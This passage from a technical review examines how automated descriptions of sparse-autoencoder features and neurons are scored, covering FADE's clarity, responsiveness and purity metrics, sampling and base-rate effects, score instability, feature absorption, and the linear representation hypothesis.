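The maximum activation suits features that respond to a particular word, but it hides some of their failures. Puri and colleagues describe feature 475 of a Gemma Scope SAE as responding to the token "self" in object-oriented code, but the feature doesn't fire on some occurrences of the word. If a line of code contains "self" three times and the feature fires on only one, the line still counts as strongly activating.

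Longer texts also have more chances to reach a high maximum activation. FADE's test sentences average about 25 tokens. If a feature fires by accident on one token in a thousand, it fires on about 2.5% of texts of that length, but on 12% of texts with 128 tokens. This could affect clarity, which compares natural sentences with texts written by the evaluating LLM. Puri and colleagues ask the LLM to vary the length of these texts. If the generated texts are longer on average than the natural sentences, part of the difference in activation will come from their length.

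The maximum is least suitable for topic, style and tone, which are spread over many tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead trains SAEs that compute one activation for a whole passage of 128 tokens. The explainer is told to summarise the topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function that the passages share, and not to look for a trigger token. The scorer then judges complete passages, so the activation and the label refer to the same unit of text. However, such a feature can't show which words in the passage matter.

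### Why random text can stand in for text without the concept

To score clarity, Puri and colleagues treat unrated natural sentences as texts without the concept. They prefer this to having an LLM write such texts, which they compare to asking someone not to think about pink elephants. Random sentences avoid that problem, but some will contain the concept by chance. Concept sparsity is the assumption that this happens too rarely to matter.

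We can calculate how much it matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the random sentences that contain the concept, and suppose that these activate the feature in the same way as the written texts do. Let $A$ be the AUC against sentences that really lack the concept. When we compare a written text with a random sentence, there are two possibilities:

- With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the sentence lacks the concept, and the written text has the higher activation with probability $A$.
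- With probability $\varepsilon$ the sentence contains the concept, and the written text has the higher activation with probability ½, because both activations follow the same distribution.

The measured AUC is therefore

$$A' = (1-\varepsilon)A + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon$$

and the Gini coefficient becomes

$$2A' - 1 = (1-\varepsilon)(2A-1)$$

The measured value is the true value multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of random sentences that contain the concept. A true value of 0.9 becomes 0.89 if 1% of the random sentences contain the concept, 0.81 if 10% do, and 0.54 if 40% do. Above about 44%, it falls below 0.5, the minimum for the steering test.

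Errors by the rater have a similar effect on responsiveness. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the sentences labelled as having the concept actually lack it, a share $\beta$ of those labelled as lacking it actually have it, and the errors are independent of the activation. The Gini coefficient is then multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$. In the comparison with GPT-4o, if GPT-4o mini gave a 2 to 1% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated 0, it would add about 2,400 wrong examples to the 15,600 on which the two agree. The share $\alpha$ would be at least 13%, or slightly less if some of GPT-4o's 1s also became 2s and we count those as correct. A responsiveness of 0.9 would drop to about 0.78. Even a low error rate on texts without the concept can therefore reduce responsiveness noticeably, because there are so many such texts.

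In practice the errors are probably not independent of the activation. A sentence about courts may weakly activate a feature for legal contracts and also mislead the rater into giving it a 2. Such errors would lower the score less than independent errors would, or even raise it.

### Concepts that are too common or too rare

Commas, the past tense and English prose are too common for random text to serve as a control. Some broad topics are also too common in some datasets. Biomedical papers and abstracts from PubMed make up about a quarter of the text that Puri and colleagues extracted from the Pile. If their test sentences contain the same share, a feature that detects biomedical writing perfectly would have a clarity of only about 0.75. The same feature and description could score close to 1 on chat logs with little biomedical text.

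Responsiveness and purity avoid this problem because the evaluating LLM rates the sentences they use. However, both need enough examples of the concept. A rare concept is manageable if the description is correct, because the right sentences then rank at the top by feature activation. Fifteen examples in the whole dataset, or about three per million sentences, could be enough.

If the description is wrong, the feature doesn't help to find examples of the concept. Suppose the described concept occurs in one sentence in a thousand and is unrelated to the feature. The first 500 rated sentences will contain half an example on average. FADE draws a second batch when there are fewer than 15 examples, which here raises the expected total to one. Puri and colleagues don't describe any further step. If the software computes a score from a single example, a neuron whose activations have no ties will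 average 0.5 on responsiveness by chance. The average is about 0.2 with five examples and 0.12 with fifteen. For SAE features, ties at zero keep most of these chance scores low. For neurons, it would be useful to publish the number of concept texts next to each score.

Preparing the text can also remove a concept from it. Puri and colleagues cut their text into sentences, which removed the line breaks. Several features of the larger Gemma Scope SAE respond to new lines, so the explainer received unrelated sentences and wrote incorrect descriptions. For example, it described feature 3286 as "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". They saw the same problem with indentation and with the marker that opens every text, and they link these features to a small cluster of low responsiveness scores. They prepared the test sentences the same way, so even the correct description,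 "new line", would have had no examples to be scored on.

### How precision depends on the base rate

The base rate is the share of texts that contain the concept. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the share of texts without the concept on which the feature fires. Its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table shows a feature that fires on 90% of texts with the concept and on 1% of texts without it, always at the same strength. With ties counted as half, its Gini coefficient is $r-f$, which doesn't depend on the base rate.

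| Texts with the concept | Precision | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.89 |

In a million sentences, a concept with a base rate of 0.1% occurs in 1,000. If a feature fires on 900 of these and on 9,990 of the other 999,000, most of its activations are false alarms, even though it misclassifies only about 1% of all the sentences.

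A low purity can therefore mean that the feature responds to a second concept, or just that the described concept is rare and the feature is slightly noisy. Because purity depends on how common the concept is, scores from different datasets are not directly comparable. A feature for court opinions should have a higher purity on the Pile, which contains many of them, than on chat logs.

Oversampling strong activations doesn't remove this effect. FADE chooses sentences by their activation, regardless of whether they contain the concept, so among sentences with similar activations, the share with the concept should be about the same in the sample as in the whole dataset. A test with equal numbers of texts with and without the concept would instead give this feature a precision of 0.99, however rare the concept is in ordinary text.

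### Which sentences FADE rates

FADE rates the 50 most strongly activating sentences and 450 others, drawn in equal numbers from four bands of the dataset, which is ranked by activation. The last column of the table gives the number of sentences in each band divided by the number rated.

| Band | Sentences in the band | Rated | Sentences per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 2.7 million | about 112 | 24,000 |
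| 50% to 75% | 1.4 million | about 112 | 12,000 |
| 75% to 95% | 1.1 million | about 112 | 9,700 |
| Top 5% | 270,000 | about 112 | 2,400 |

Including the 50 strongest, about a third of the rated sentences come from the top 5%. Without this oversampling, a feature that fires on 1% of the dataset would fire on only five of 500 random sentences, and most of its behaviour would go untested.

However, the sample contains very few of the feature's misses. Suppose a concept occurs in one sentence in a thousand, and an SAE feature fires on only a tenth of these sentences and on nothing else. The 50 sentences with the strongest activations all contain the concept. The other 450 include, on average, fewer than one sentence that contains the concept but on which the feature does not fire. Responsiveness and purity are therefore both close to 1 on this sample, even though the description is ten times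 too broad. On the full dataset, the Gini coefficient would be 0.1, because nine out of ten sentences with the concept tie with the sentences that lack it.

The second draw doesn't help, because the first batch already has more than 15 examples. Clarity helps only if the written texts resemble the natural examples that the feature misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) make the related point that a feature's activating examples can't show how often it fails to activate on similar texts.

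One possible correction is to weight each rating by the number of sentences it represents. The result would then be roughly right on average, but it would vary greatly from one sample to the next because a single miss in the lowest band would count as 24,000 sentences. It is better to plan the sampling with the weights in mind, a method called importance sampling. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used it to decide which images to show to human raters, and estimated that it cost about 30 times less than uniform sampling. They also combined several noisy ratings with a Bayesian method, which reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. They tested both methods on vision models, so the savings may differ for text.

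### How much the scores depend on the sample

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how stable scores are when the researcher changes one part of the procedure. They scored SAE features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, on simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity. They varied the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the description.

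Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation,

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

where the first variance is between features and the second is within the same feature across conditions. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the condition changes. A value near 0 means that a feature's score under one condition says almost nothing about its score under another. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly below 0. For purity, the results were:

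| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The random draw accounted for 67% of the variance in purity on one model and 62% on the other. The ten or twenty features with the highest purity on one draw overlapped with those on another draw about as much as would be expected by chance. A researcher who picks the purest features for further study could be choosing them largely at random.

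Differences between text collections are harder to interpret, because a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text.

These results probably overstate the problem for FADE. Van der Ben and colleagues used only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens per collection, so a feature that fires on one passage in a thousand has about ten activating examples. FADE's dataset is more than 500 times larger. Chance can still have some effect on scores based on 500 rated sentences, and the choice of examples for the explainer can change the description itself.

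Average scores were much steadier than the scores of single features. Across the four text collections, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. FADE's comparisons of methods, which average over 1,000 features, are therefore more reliable than its scores for individual features. Small differences between averages still need care, because for every metric and both models, the four procedural choices together explained more of the variance than the type of SAE, which never explained more than 11%.

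van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws. They treat an ICC below 0.5 as a warning that the scores are unreliable, and they want the overlap between lists of top features to be at least twice what chance would produce. They also ask researchers to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Their own estimates are approximate, since they used one scoring model, one layer per language model and between 100 and 267 features per condition.

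### Scores that don't require the description

Sampling can also make it possible to answer correctly without reading the description. In the fuzzing tests that Chen examined, a rule that only checks whether the middle token is marked did better than language models that read the description. That result depends partly on where the rebuilt marks fall. If the marks on the non-activating examples are placed at random, the rule does better on only 523 of 1,001 stored test runs, so it is not clearly better than the language models.

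A rule that only counts the marks is less vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't depend on where they are. The software placed an average of 3.6 marks on the non-activating examples and 1.9 on the activating ones, and the counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. So the shortcut probably exists even if Chen reconstructed the positions incorrectly.

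Oversampling strong activations also creates a shortcut in simulation scoring. For 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, Chen used the top-and-random test sets from Bills and colleagues to score a predictor that was given each passage's average activation but no information about individual tokens. Its average correlation was 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. No real simulator has the true averages, but the result shows that one could score well just by recognising which passages activate the neuron strongly, without identifying which words cause the activation.

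It is less clear whether shortcuts have distorted any conclusions. Chen scored 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, once on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts and once on ordinary text cut at random positions. The average simulation score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, although the two sets also differed in length and in their mix of examples. The features' order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The result didn't meet the criterion for harm that Chen had fixed in advance.

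This is weak evidence that the rankings are safe. When Chen tried the same criterion on artificial rankings, it detected harm only once the position of the peak made up about 60% of the score. A smaller distortion could have gone unnoticed. The test was also limited to simulation with a single scorer, and language models may still make some use of the number of marks in fuzzing.

Besides the comparison with rules that ignore the description, Chen proposes shuffling the descriptions between features to check that the score drops sharply. On the randomly cut text, Jev passed both checks. It scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015.

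A shuffled baseline would also be useful for FADE's clarity score. The evaluating LLM's texts may differ from Pile sentences in style and length as well as in content. A feature that responds to polished, conversational prose could then score high on clarity with almost any description. We could check this by scoring the feature on texts the LLM wrote for other features' descriptions. If those texts activate it just as strongly, the high clarity score has little to do with the description.

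## Features that fire on too much or too little

A feature can violate feature reactivity by firing on texts without its concept or by failing to fire on texts that have it. But a wrong description can also score low when the feature is fine, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the problem is in the feature or the description.

### Bad descriptions and bad features

Puri and colleagues show four features whose scores went wrong in different ways:

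| Feature | What went wrong | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Fires on "under someone's belt", but the description is "belt" | Clarity |
| 1776 | Fires on "each", but also on many unrelated general words | Clarity, purity |
| 7657 | Fires on the described concept and on others | Purity |
| 10647 | The description is too broad | Responsiveness, purity |

Feature 128 has a bad description. The feature fires on an idiom, and quoting the whole idiom in the description would probably raise its clarity. Feature 10647 also needs a narrower description. Feature 1776 is itself the problem, because no short phrase covers both "each" and an assortment of unrelated common words. Feature 7657 is harder to classify. It is clearly polysemantic, but its description is correct though incomplete, and adding the missing concepts might raise its purity.

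One way to tell whether a low score comes from the description or the feature is to change the description and score it again. If the new description does well on clarity, responsiveness and purity, the old description was the problem. If several new descriptions also score badly, the problem may be the feature, or nobody may have tried the right description yet.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automated this search. For each candidate description, their agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. It runs them through the subject model, scores the description on seven measures, and revises it to improve the weakest scores. The first description of one feature was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found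 that the feature mainly responds to informal French.

A revised description ranked above the original for 63.5% of features when GPT-4o mini did the revising, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet (on only 60 features). These figures are less impressive than they look, because up to four revised descriptions competed against one original. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. The agent also writes the test texts from the description, so a narrow description gets an easier test. The French example is better evidence than the percentages.

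If several different descriptions do about equally well at the end, the agent marks the feature as polysemantic and reports all of them. For one feature, the scores of "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" stayed close. Reporting several descriptions makes better use of FADE's tolerance for several concepts than asking for one common concept does. The clustering method of Golimblevskaia and colleagues has the same advantage. However, descriptions can also tie because they are all poor, so the mark doesn't prove that the feature has several clear meanings.

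### Neurons, SAE features and layers

The table shows FADE's average scores for different kinds of features in Gemma-2-2b. The SAE features are all from layer 20.

| Features | Source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, layer 3 | Puri and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Neurons, layer 12 | Puri and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Neurons, layer 20 | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
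| Neurons, layer 25 | Puri and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Features of the smaller SAE have higher purity than neurons from the same layer, as expected if they respond to fewer concepts. But their clarity is lower, at 0.57 compared with 0.67 for the neurons. The gap remained when the explainer received activations as numbers instead of highlighted tokens (0.59 compared with 0.67). Puri and colleagues attribute the gap to imprecise descriptions.

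Part of the gap may instead come from how clarity works for the two kinds of features. If only half of the written texts lift an SAE feature above zero, its clarity is about 0.5. A neuron has some value on every token, and even a faint rise above its values on ordinary text increases its clarity. A neuron that responds strongly to half of the written texts and faintly to the rest could have a clarity of 1. The neurons' higher clarity therefore doesn't show that their descriptions are more precise.

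Layer 12 has the lowest scores on all three measures. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 of its features by hand and found them highly polysemantic. Layer 20 has the highest scores, but the researchers had tuned their description pipeline on that layer. The scores don't rise or fall steadily with depth, and they cover only four layers of one model.

Increasing the number of SAE features lowered every score. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes each one harder for the explainer to name. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. The explainer receives excerpts that activate the geometry feature, which contain equations and proofs, and outputs "mathematics". The evaluating LLM then generates texts about all four subjects. If only the geometry texts,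 a quarter of the total, activate the feature, its clarity is 0.25.

Responsiveness and purity would fall less than clarity, because FADE oversamples strong activations and so leaves few sentences about the other three subjects in the sample. The table fits this pattern. From the smaller to the larger SAE, clarity fell by 0.11 with the authors' own descriptions and by 0.14 with Neuronpedia's, while responsiveness and purity never fell by more than 0.07.

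A more exact notation might help with such fine distinctions. In the pattern language of Boggust and colleagues, a description can name an exact string, all forms of a word, or a category of meaning, and it can restrict any of these to a context. For example, a pattern for colour words in the context of politics matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". Patterns can also list alternatives, so one description could cover several unrelated concepts.

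Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer from three sets of SAEs, on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b. The patterns were about as accurate as ordinary descriptions, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two ordinary methods. On clarity, they scored higher than one of these methods in all three sets and no lower than the other. The notation makes it easy to write "geometry" instead of "mathematics", but the explainer still has to identify that the excerpts are all about geometry.

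### Features that miss similar texts

Larger SAEs could also score worse because their features fire less reliably. FADE can't distinguish this from imprecise descriptions, since it always starts from a description. Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring a feature's sensitivity without describing it.

For each feature, Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 short excerpts that activate it. Ten came from the strongest activations and five from the rest of the range, with stronger activations more likely to be drawn. They showed the excerpts to GPT-4.1 mini and asked for ten new texts with the same properties. Sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, they also gave the language model an automatically written description, and fewer of its texts activated the feature. They think some of the descriptions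 were too general, which supports Puri and colleagues' explanation for low clarity.

The main experiment used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Of 10,000 features drawn at random, only 2,061 passed two filters. A feature had to be common enough to yield 15 excerpts, and still fire on at least 90% of them after they were cut to about 21 tokens. The second filter ensures that a miss isn't just due to missing context. But the filters exclude rare features and those that depend on longer passages, so the results provide little evidence about either.

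Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, the usual standard, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. With only ten texts per feature, a feature that fires on 80% of similar texts would fire on five or fewer about 3% of the time. Some of the 82 may therefore be more sensitive than these results suggest, but chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

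The language model might also have written texts that weren't similar to a feature's activating excerpts. To check this, human annotators compared new texts with the excerpts, without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated". The samples are too small to rule out a difference of ten or even twenty percentage points, and at least one annotator was an author of the paper, but irrelevant texts evidently didn't cause most of the failures to activate.

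A feature that misses such texts may still follow a consistent rule, but one narrower than the concept people infer from 15 excerpts. Either way, someone who uses the feature to detect harmful requests will miss some that look just like the ones it catches.

Average sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same decline in seven types of SAEs on two language models, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of large SAEs. At a given size, sensitivity was lower in SAEs that keep fewer features active at once. The features of larger SAEs are harder to describe, and they also fail to fire on more of the texts that resemble their own examples.

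### Splitting and absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain one way such misses arise. They consider a broad parent concept, such as words starting with S, and a narrower child concept that never appears without it, such as the word "short".

In feature splitting, an SAE represents a general concept with several features for its parts instead of one feature for the whole. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". If nine out of ten words starting with the letter are lower-case, the two features have recalls of 0.9 and 0.1 for "starts with L". Each feature still has full recall for its own part, so more specific descriptions would fix the low recall.

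Feature absorption is harder to spot. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for "short", and suppose that the model represents the word "short" as $s+t$. Absorption then happens in four steps:

1. With one feature for each concept, the SAE needs two active features to rebuild $s+t$.
2. Training charges a price of $\lambda$ for every active feature, so the word costs $2\lambda$.
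3. If the direction of the "short" feature changes from $t$ to $s+t$, that feature can rebuild the whole vector alone.
4. The "starts with S" feature can now stay at zero on "short", which saves $\lambda$ without making the copy any less accurate.

The result is a feature that fires on words starting with S, except "short". Some SAEs are instead trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations, which favors the same result. If all directions have length 1 and $s$ and $t$ are at right angles, the sum falls from 2 to about 1.41.

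Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data, where they knew the correct answer. They created four concepts, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, and trained an SAE with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one of the rarer concepts occurred only with the common one, the feature for the common concept stopped firing on inputs that contained both. It fired on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, which lowered its recall to 0.8 but left its precision perfect.

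Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b. One feature fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for variants of "short" fires instead. The "short" feature's direction points only slightly towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the first feature's, but the feature activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of first-letter information. Setting the "short" feature to zero made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter of "short". Doing so no longer had a significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, so the first-letter information had moved into the "short" feature.

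Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in all of them. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features, and Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity under the same two conditions. Absorption probably explains part of that decline, but neither group measured how much. Chanin and colleagues think their count is too low, because it includes only cases in which the main feature doesn't fire at all and one other feature clearly takes over. However, they studied only first letters, and because thousands of words share each letter, a first-letter feature has unusually many child features that could absorb it.

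FADE would often miss absorption, because a sentence that contains "short" may well have another word that starts with S and activates the feature. Unlike with splitting, a better description isn't a practical solution, because it would have to list every exception.

A concept can also be split among several features that each fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call this sharding. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, they found one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The features fired 316 and 57 times in their sample, but only 7 times together. Their directions are similar, though, and adding either one made the model more likely to write the same word, "aim". Among pairs of features with similar directions, 21.5% fired mostly in different places, as in sharding. In 15.3%, one feature fired mostly where the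 other did, which is compatible with absorption.

### Second meanings and misleading datasets

A feature may also have a second meaning that the test doesn't cover. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which make up only about one token in 10,000. A small random sample probably contains neither. Any description that predicts the feature won't fire on that sample then gets a perfect score, even if it leaves out Los Angeles.

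FADE avoids this problem because it always includes the 50 most strongly activating sentences. But if every Socrates sentence activates the feature more than every Los Angeles sentence, the description "Socrates" has a purity of 1, because the Los Angeles sentences rank too low to count against it. Purity can therefore reveal a second meaning only if some sentences with that meaning activate the feature as strongly as sentences with the first.

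Zhang and Wang's own test can catch meanings that activate the feature less strongly. Each question gives a language model three texts, one each with low, medium and high activation for the feature, and the model has to put them in order using only the description. Guessing gets the exact order right one time in six. If the medium text is about Los Angeles, the description "Socrates" gives no reason to rank it above the low one.

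Zhang and Wang applied this test to more than 600 SAEs and grouped the features by dominance, the share of the SAE's total activation that a feature accounts for. The order was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it appeared in about 65% of the SAEs, and it matters because the most dominant features account for most of what the SAE represents. However, the difference was not significant for two of the seven types of SAEs, including the type that Gemma Scope uses. Zhang and Wang think the sparsity settings they chose for those two types might be the reason.

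The choice of dataset can also hide meanings. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate single neurons in the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of 164,246 Quora questions suggested one concept, while those from other datasets suggested different ones. According to a summary in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), the concepts from different datasets were entirely unrelated.

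For example, suppose a neuron activates at 9 on recipes, 8 on sports results and 7 on song lyrics. It looks like a recipe neuron in a dataset with all three, a sports neuron if the recipes are removed, and a lyrics neuron if the sports results are removed too. Each description fits the top examples in its dataset but omits the other kinds of text that activate the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Holding back part of one dataset for testing, as Puri and colleagues did with the Pile, doesn't solve the problem, because whatever is missing from one part is probably missing from the other. Clarity is the only one of FADE's three input-side scores that uses texts from outside the dataset, but the evaluating LLM writes those texts from the description, so they wouldn't cover the missing concepts either.

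### Features that don't reflect what the model has learned

Some features are hard to describe because they are by-products of training the SAE. In many language models, a few tokens produce extremely large values in a few entries of the internal vector. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variation between vectors. An SAE has to rebuild that direction, but many different combinations of features can do so, and which one it learns depends on the random starting point of its training.

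The features that researchers are most likely to study are also the least likely to reappear when an SAE is retrained. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much the model's predictions got worse when they set each feature to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

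They then removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. Descriptions of the 100 most important features predicted activations better in most of the models they tested, but scores fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2b. For Pythia-1.4B, the AUC rose from 0.551, which is close to chance, to 0.732. When the two language models that wrote and scored the descriptions switched roles, it rose from 0.669 to 0.743. Pythia-1.4B's low scores were therefore partly due to which features ranked as most important, and not only to how well the explainer described them.

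FADE's averages are probably not much affected, because Puri and colleagues drew features at random and only about 1% of an SAE's features jointly reconstruct the dominant direction. In Gemma-2-2b, that direction is also weaker than in most of the other models, and its top features mostly recur from one SAE to the next.

A feature can also be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. Some copies were the models before any training. Others had new random parameters with the same average and spread as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the parts that convert between tokens and vectors.

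The researchers used fuzzing to score descriptions of 100 features per SAE. For the larger models, features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained model, but the gap was clearer for the smallest models. A further control used the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. Its scores were near chance. Because this control used the same test layout, the layout alone probably doesn't explain the other scores.

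Features from a model with random parameters can score highly because the model still turns the same word into a similar vector each time. An SAE can learn a feature for the word "dog" from these vectors, and the description "the word 'dog'" would be correct. The feature also satisfies feature reactivity, since it activates much more strongly when its concept is present. A good score shows that the description fits the feature, but not that the model learned the concept in training or uses it for anything.

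Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found a difference that the scores had not shown. In the random copies, most features responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, but they recommend scoring a random copy as a baseline and measuring how abstract the features are.

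They didn't test FADE, but its clarity, responsiveness and purity scores also depend only on activations, so a detector for a single word in a random model should do well on all three. Scoring well on faithfulness would be much harder, because a model with random parameters can't write coherent text about any concept, with or without steering.

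## Why concepts are expected to be encoded linearly

A feature is a single number, so it can match a description only if the model encodes the described concept in a form that one number can capture. Researchers usually expect this because of the linear representation hypothesis. However, they use "linear" for at least three different claims, and most description scores require only a weak form of one of them.

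### Three meanings of "linear"

The claims concern how a concept relates to the internal vector that a model computes for a token:

- Reading: some weighted sum of the vector's entries gives the value of the concept.
- Writing: when the concept is present, the model adds a fixed direction to the vector, on top of the directions for other concepts.
- Strength: the more strongly a text expresses the concept, the higher the activation.

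Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate reading from writing. Let $f$ be the vector and $z_i$ the strength of concept $i$ in the text. Writing then means

$$f = \sum_i z_i\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction that the model adds for concept $i$. Reading means

$$|\langle b_i, f\rangle - z_i| < \epsilon$$

where $\langle b_i, f\rangle$ is the sum of the vector's entries, weighted by the entries of $b_i$. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis through writing alone, with the vector as a sum of concept vectors.

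The direction used to write a concept can differ from the weights used to read it. Suppose a model with two-entry vectors writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 gets the vector (2.6, 0.8). Reading it with the weights (1, −0.75) gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct strength of "cat", because these weights cancel whatever the model wrote for "happy". Using the "cat" direction as the weights gives 2.6, which includes 0.6 from "happy". An SAE also reads with its encoder and writes with its decoder. Garg and colleagues note some confusion about which of the two is a feature's true direction. In their account, every concept has both a direction for writing and weights for reading.

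Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), the feature activates most strongly only when the bridge is present, while similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks might still activate it weakly. Activation therefore falls as texts get further from the concept, but that doesn't show that it rises steadily with how much a text is about the bridge.

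FADE's clarity, responsiveness and purity depend only on the order of the activations. A feature therefore has to rank texts with the concept above texts without it, but the claim about strength doesn't have to hold.

An SAE's encoder computes weighted sums, so high responsiveness is direct evidence that a weighted sum can pick out the concept at that layer, on that text. Low responsiveness is weaker evidence that no weighted sum can, since other weights might work. Faithfulness also depends on whether adding a direction can write the concept into the activation vector, because steering an SAE feature adds more of its decoder direction to that vector.

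### A claim that evidence can refute

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the term's popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which claimed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. The survey counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Smith (2024) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent *all* the features they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent *some* of them this way. One counterexample refutes the strong version, and researchers have found several, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in the counterexample. Neither version establishes whether a particular description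 can score well, because that depends on whether the model encodes the concept in that description linearly.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose to tie every claim to a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it, a feature $f$ (a concept, in the terms used here) and a dataset $D$. A model forms a linear representation of the concept if there are weights $W$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\,\ell_f\!\left(W\,\mathrm{emb}^{(l)}_M(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

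Here $\mathrm{emb}^{(l)}_M(x)$ is the model's vector for input $x$ at location $l$, $y_f(x)$ is the correct value of the concept, $\ell_f$ measures the error, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error the researcher will accept. For a yes-or-no concept, the error can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ requires at least 95% accuracy.

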